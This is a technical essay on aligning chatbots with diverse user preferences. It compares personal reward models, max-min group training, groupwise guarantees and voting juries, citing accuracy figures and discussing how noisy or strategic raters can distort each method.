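When a chatbot has no information about who is asking, answering in proportion to users' preferences satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If 80% of users want A and 20% want B, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 80% of users. One that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on average. Minority users get the answer they want a fifth of the time instead of never, but majority users miss out on theirs a fifth of the time.

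The trade-off was similar in a test that simulated pairwise choices from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a randomly chosen film, the proportional method's picks won 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for the pooled reward's pick. But the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share, whereas the pooled reward gave all but one film nothing. The gains were smaller for a language model trained on comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1. When answers differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. When answers differed in style, it got 50%, compared with 38% under DPO.

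The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a fraction w of the raters can't raise its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2, which is 60% when the group is a fifth of the raters.

The method assumes that raters never make errors, so it counts their errors as minority preferences, which is the opposite mistake to that of methods that discount dissent. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 30% of the time, the chatbot gives B 30% of the time, although nobody prefers it.

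### Inferring each rater's taste

When a dataset shows which choices came from the same rater, a method can learn a separate reward for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each rater's taste by a short list of numbers, z, and learn a reward that depends on both the answer and z. Training repeats these steps:

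1. An encoder network reads a few of one rater's choices and returns a normal distribution over z.
2. The computer draws a z from that distribution.
3. The reward model predicts another of the rater's choices as σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).
4. Both networks are adjusted to raise the log-probability of the actual choice, minus the KL divergence between the distribution over z and its prior.

This method uses variational inference to estimate a rater's taste, represented by a latent variable z. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z from the answers, and that estimate determines which reward is used.

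Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated rater, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and removed the answer pairs on which both agreed or were undecided. A pooled Boltzmann model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of the choices and the new method 74.7%. With four kinds of rater, the pooled model predicted 53.5% and the new method 61.5%. A pooled reward can't beat 50% when two equally common raters always disagree, so the test shows that the encoder can tell known tastes apart, but it doesn't show that real raters have tastes the encoder would find. The new method still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of a new user's answers.

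The scale of the reward is again a problem, because choices determine only the product βΔ. The learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all tastes. The researchers therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the rater would prefer the answer to others, which is in effect a personal Borda score. This limits the effect of differences in β, but it also hides how much each rater cares.

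Low-rank methods describe taste more simply. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that a few shared rewards, called a basis, can be combined to give everyone's reward:

r(answer, rater) = w₁R₁(answer) + w₂R₂(answer) + …

The algorithm fits the basis and all the raters' weights together by minimising the Boltzmann loss. It first averages the loss over each rater's labels, so raters who label a lot don't dominate. For a new rater, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only that rater's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same formula and trains on prompts that several identified raters have judged.

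LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so a careless rater can look like a moderate one. Suppose one basis reward scores long answers 2 higher than short ones, and another scores short answers 2 higher than long ones. A careful rater with a true gap of 2 in favour of long answers gets a weight of 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second. If a rater with the same true gap has a β of 0.25, the choices imply a gap of only 0.5, and the weights become 0.625 and 0.375.

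### Do personal rewards help with real raters?

The most direct test so far found no benefit. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part, and allows negative weights. Setting the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute.

The study used 200 people from Community Alignment, a large multi-country dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of new choices, and fitting the part of the model shared by everyone raised this to 67%. Adding the parts specific to each person changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. These personal parts gave no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset either. For people who were not in the training data, fitting personal weights to five comparisons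 made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone.

LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the existing reward model. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. Bose and colleagues had reported higher accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues, citing correspondence with Bose's team, say a bug in data preparation affected those figures.

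The new method finds personal preferences when they are strong and simple. For simulated people whose tastes often conflicted, a reward fitted to each person predicted 91% of choices, while a shared reward predicted 52%. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

The result on real data has several possible explanations. Raters' own preferences may be weak or unstable, which would fit the inconsistency Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM. The method also relied on embeddings from an existing reward model, which may not represent features that only a few people care about. Average accuracy can also hide a small group's gains. If 2% of people gained 10 points and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the noise.

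Success on simulated raters is poor evidence that personal rewards will help real ones. But I would not conclude that real minorities have no distinct preferences.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward for each group and then train one chatbot to do as well as possible for the group that is worst off. Their case against a single reward rests on an impossibility theorem. For a group with share η, they prove that the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

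ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are and D limits the size of the features. A chatbot trained on the pooled reward then falls short of the best chatbot for that group, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

For example, if one group picks A over B 90% of the time and everyone else does so 10% of the time, the group's own reward gap is 2.2 in favour of A. If the group makes up half the raters, the pooled gap is zero. If it makes up a fifth, 26% of all choices are for A and the pooled gap is 1.05 in favour of B.

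The theorem compares the shared chatbot with one built for a single group. No shared chatbot could match that standard for two groups with opposite tastes, so the theorem doesn't show that max-min training is the right compromise. That conclusion depends on the egalitarian principle that the worst-off group should have priority.

The algorithm has two stages. The first finds the groups:

1. Choose the number of groups and start a Boltzmann reward model for each.
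2. Assign each rater to the model that gives their choices the highest probability.
3. Refit each model to its own raters, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.

The second stage trains the chatbot. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

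In the larger experiments, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. This is how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority raters per minority rater | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With only twice as many majority raters, the pooled model was already no better than a coin toss for the minority.

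The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The algorithm sorted every rater into the right group after four rounds, but the groups were equally large. For one pair of groups, the max-min chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% and 60.0% of contests. A pooled reward trained on ten majority raters per minority rater scored 55.1% and 45.1%, while one trained on equal groups, which is the fairer comparison, scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

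### When the worst-off group has the fewest labels

A group that needs help may also have too few labels for a model to learn its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026) found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups approached parity on film reviews.

Its remedy resembles the low-rank methods but models groups instead of individuals. It estimates shared features from all the data and each group's weights on those features from that group's labels. The paper's bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, whereas the bound for separate reward models shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from the group.

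The researchers tested both methods on simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted mostly positive text with some weight on conciseness. For maths problems, the majority mainly wanted short answers, the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, and both gave some weight to correctness. These are the minority's average scores:

| Minority's share of labels | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
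|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training on the true rewards scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, it did slightly worse once the minority had 15% of the labels. Shrinkage towards an average similarly helps a group with little data and can hurt one with more. Both minorities were designed to have something in common with the majority, and a group with nothing in common would probably gain less from sharing.

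### Spam and strategic raters

Max-min training has to compare rewards between groups. Raters' choices don't determine the zero point or scale of a group's reward, so this comparison gives unreliable raters an advantage.

Suppose one group prefers A by 4 and another prefers B by 4, each group's reward for its less-preferred answer is zero, and there is no penalty for changing the original model. Max-min training then produces a model that gives each answer half the time. If the second group has β = 0.25 but the developer assumes β = 1, that group's fitted gap is only 1. Training then raises B's share to 80%, which equalizes the two groups' average fitted rewards.

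Spammers do even better. If a group of raters who choose at random appeared, by chance, to prefer B by 0.1, the algorithm would give B 98% of the time. Rescaling every group's rewards to the same range would reduce this to 50%, which is still far too much for people who expressed no preference.

SharedRep-RLHF supports the same conclusion. Under its assumptions, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal chatbot spreads its answers most evenly (has the highest entropy). Random raters have a nearly flat reward, so they are likely to be that group unless the original model already favours a few answers. Max-min training can therefore give inconsistent raters more influence, whereas reliability weighting reduces it. Asking raters some questions twice would help to identify a group of spammers.

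A group can also gain by lying. Suppose one group values A at 1, a compromise at 0.6 and B at 0, while another values B at 1, the compromise at 0.6 and A at 0. Max-min training chooses the compromise. If the first group makes the compromise look worth only 0.5 to it, the chatbot gives A 9% of the time. The first group's true average rises to 0.64 and the other's falls to 0.55.

### A guarantee for each group

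Groupwise learning doesn't compare one group's reward with another's. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare what each group gets with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Their algorithm, GLHF, needs one comparison per rater and allows people to belong to several groups:

1. Start every group with the same mix of answers and the same weight.
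2. When a rater arrives, blend the mixes of all the rater's groups according to the groups' weights.
3. Ask the rater to compare an answer drawn from the blend with another answer picked at random.
4. In each of the rater's groups, shift the mix towards the winner and away from the loser. Raise the group's weight if its own mix would have done better than the blend, and lower it if it would have done worse.
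5. After the last rater, give each user the average of all the blends for that user's combination of groups.

With enough data, no group on average prefers any fixed mix to GLHF's answers by more than a small margin. If all raters follow the Boltzmann model with the same β, the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for Nash learning across the whole population also holds within every group. The algorithm doesn't require the value of β. The bound improves to nearly 1 for a group if almost all its members have the same favourite answer and the chatbot can give that answer within the limit on changes to the original model.

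The total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the group's share, so halving the share doubles the total. With four answers and six groups, the bound guarantees a margin of at most 10 percentage points only after about 190,000 comparisons from the group. That means about 1.9 million comparisons in total for a group with a 10% share and about 20 million for one with a 1% share. Adding more groups increases the total much less, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups.

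In practice, GLHF did well with far less data. The researchers used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one choice per person, always for the coffee with the higher rating. The six overlapping groups included everyone, as well as groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Tested on other people's ratings, the methods had these average distortions for the worst-served group:

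| Method | Coffees | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the group gets 78% of the average utility it could have had, and 1.08 means 93%. Nash learning improved the average across all coffee drinkers but left several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. GLHF without groups did almost as badly as Nash learning, so GLHF's gain comes mainly from knowing the groups. The result also held when choices were noisier (β = 4), with a worst-group distortion for coffee of 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

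A language model playing different personas rated the sky answers, so the coffee result is better evidence about people. However, the researchers picked the coffee groups after looking at a tenth of the ratings. Groups chosen without seeing any ratings might help less.

Using group labels can also stereotype people. Bose and colleagues object that predefined groups overlook differences among their members, and GLHF gives the same mix to everyone with the same combination of groups. If 60% of older users and 40% of younger ones like short answers, and the two groups are equally large, giving each group its favourite satisfies 60% of people instead of 50%. The other 40% get an answer they don't like, chosen because of their age. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average within each group, so a dissenter can still lose out. But groups don't have to be demographic. A developer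 could define them by users' settings or custom instructions, which are more direct evidence of what each person wants.

### Questions that need one shared answer

Two people can get different coffees, but an online community needs one set of moderation rules. Personal and groupwise methods don't settle which rules to adopt, because someone still has to choose between the groups' answers.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes choosing decisions by vote. The system learns low-rank personal reward models, assuming β = 1 for everyone. A language model then drafts several possible decisions, a jury of the personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves its votes to those voters' next choices. Unlike a Borda count, this rule gives the same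 result if someone adds a near-copy of an option.

The jury also removes one effect of β. A ranking doesn't depend on the scale of a juror's reward, so a careless rater and a careful one with the same fitted order of preferences count equally. But the vote can't reflect how much each juror cares, and a majority can still outvote a minority. People can at least inspect and debate the voting rule and the make-up of the jury, whereas they can't see how a pooled reward combines preferences.

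Freedman tested the system on simulated people with moral values from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and found that both the voting rule and the jury's make-up could substantially change the outcome. A jury modelled on real raters might behave differently. If personal rewards add as little as they did on PRISM and Community Alignment, the jurors will nearly always agree, so those who represent the minority will rarely vote differently from the rest.
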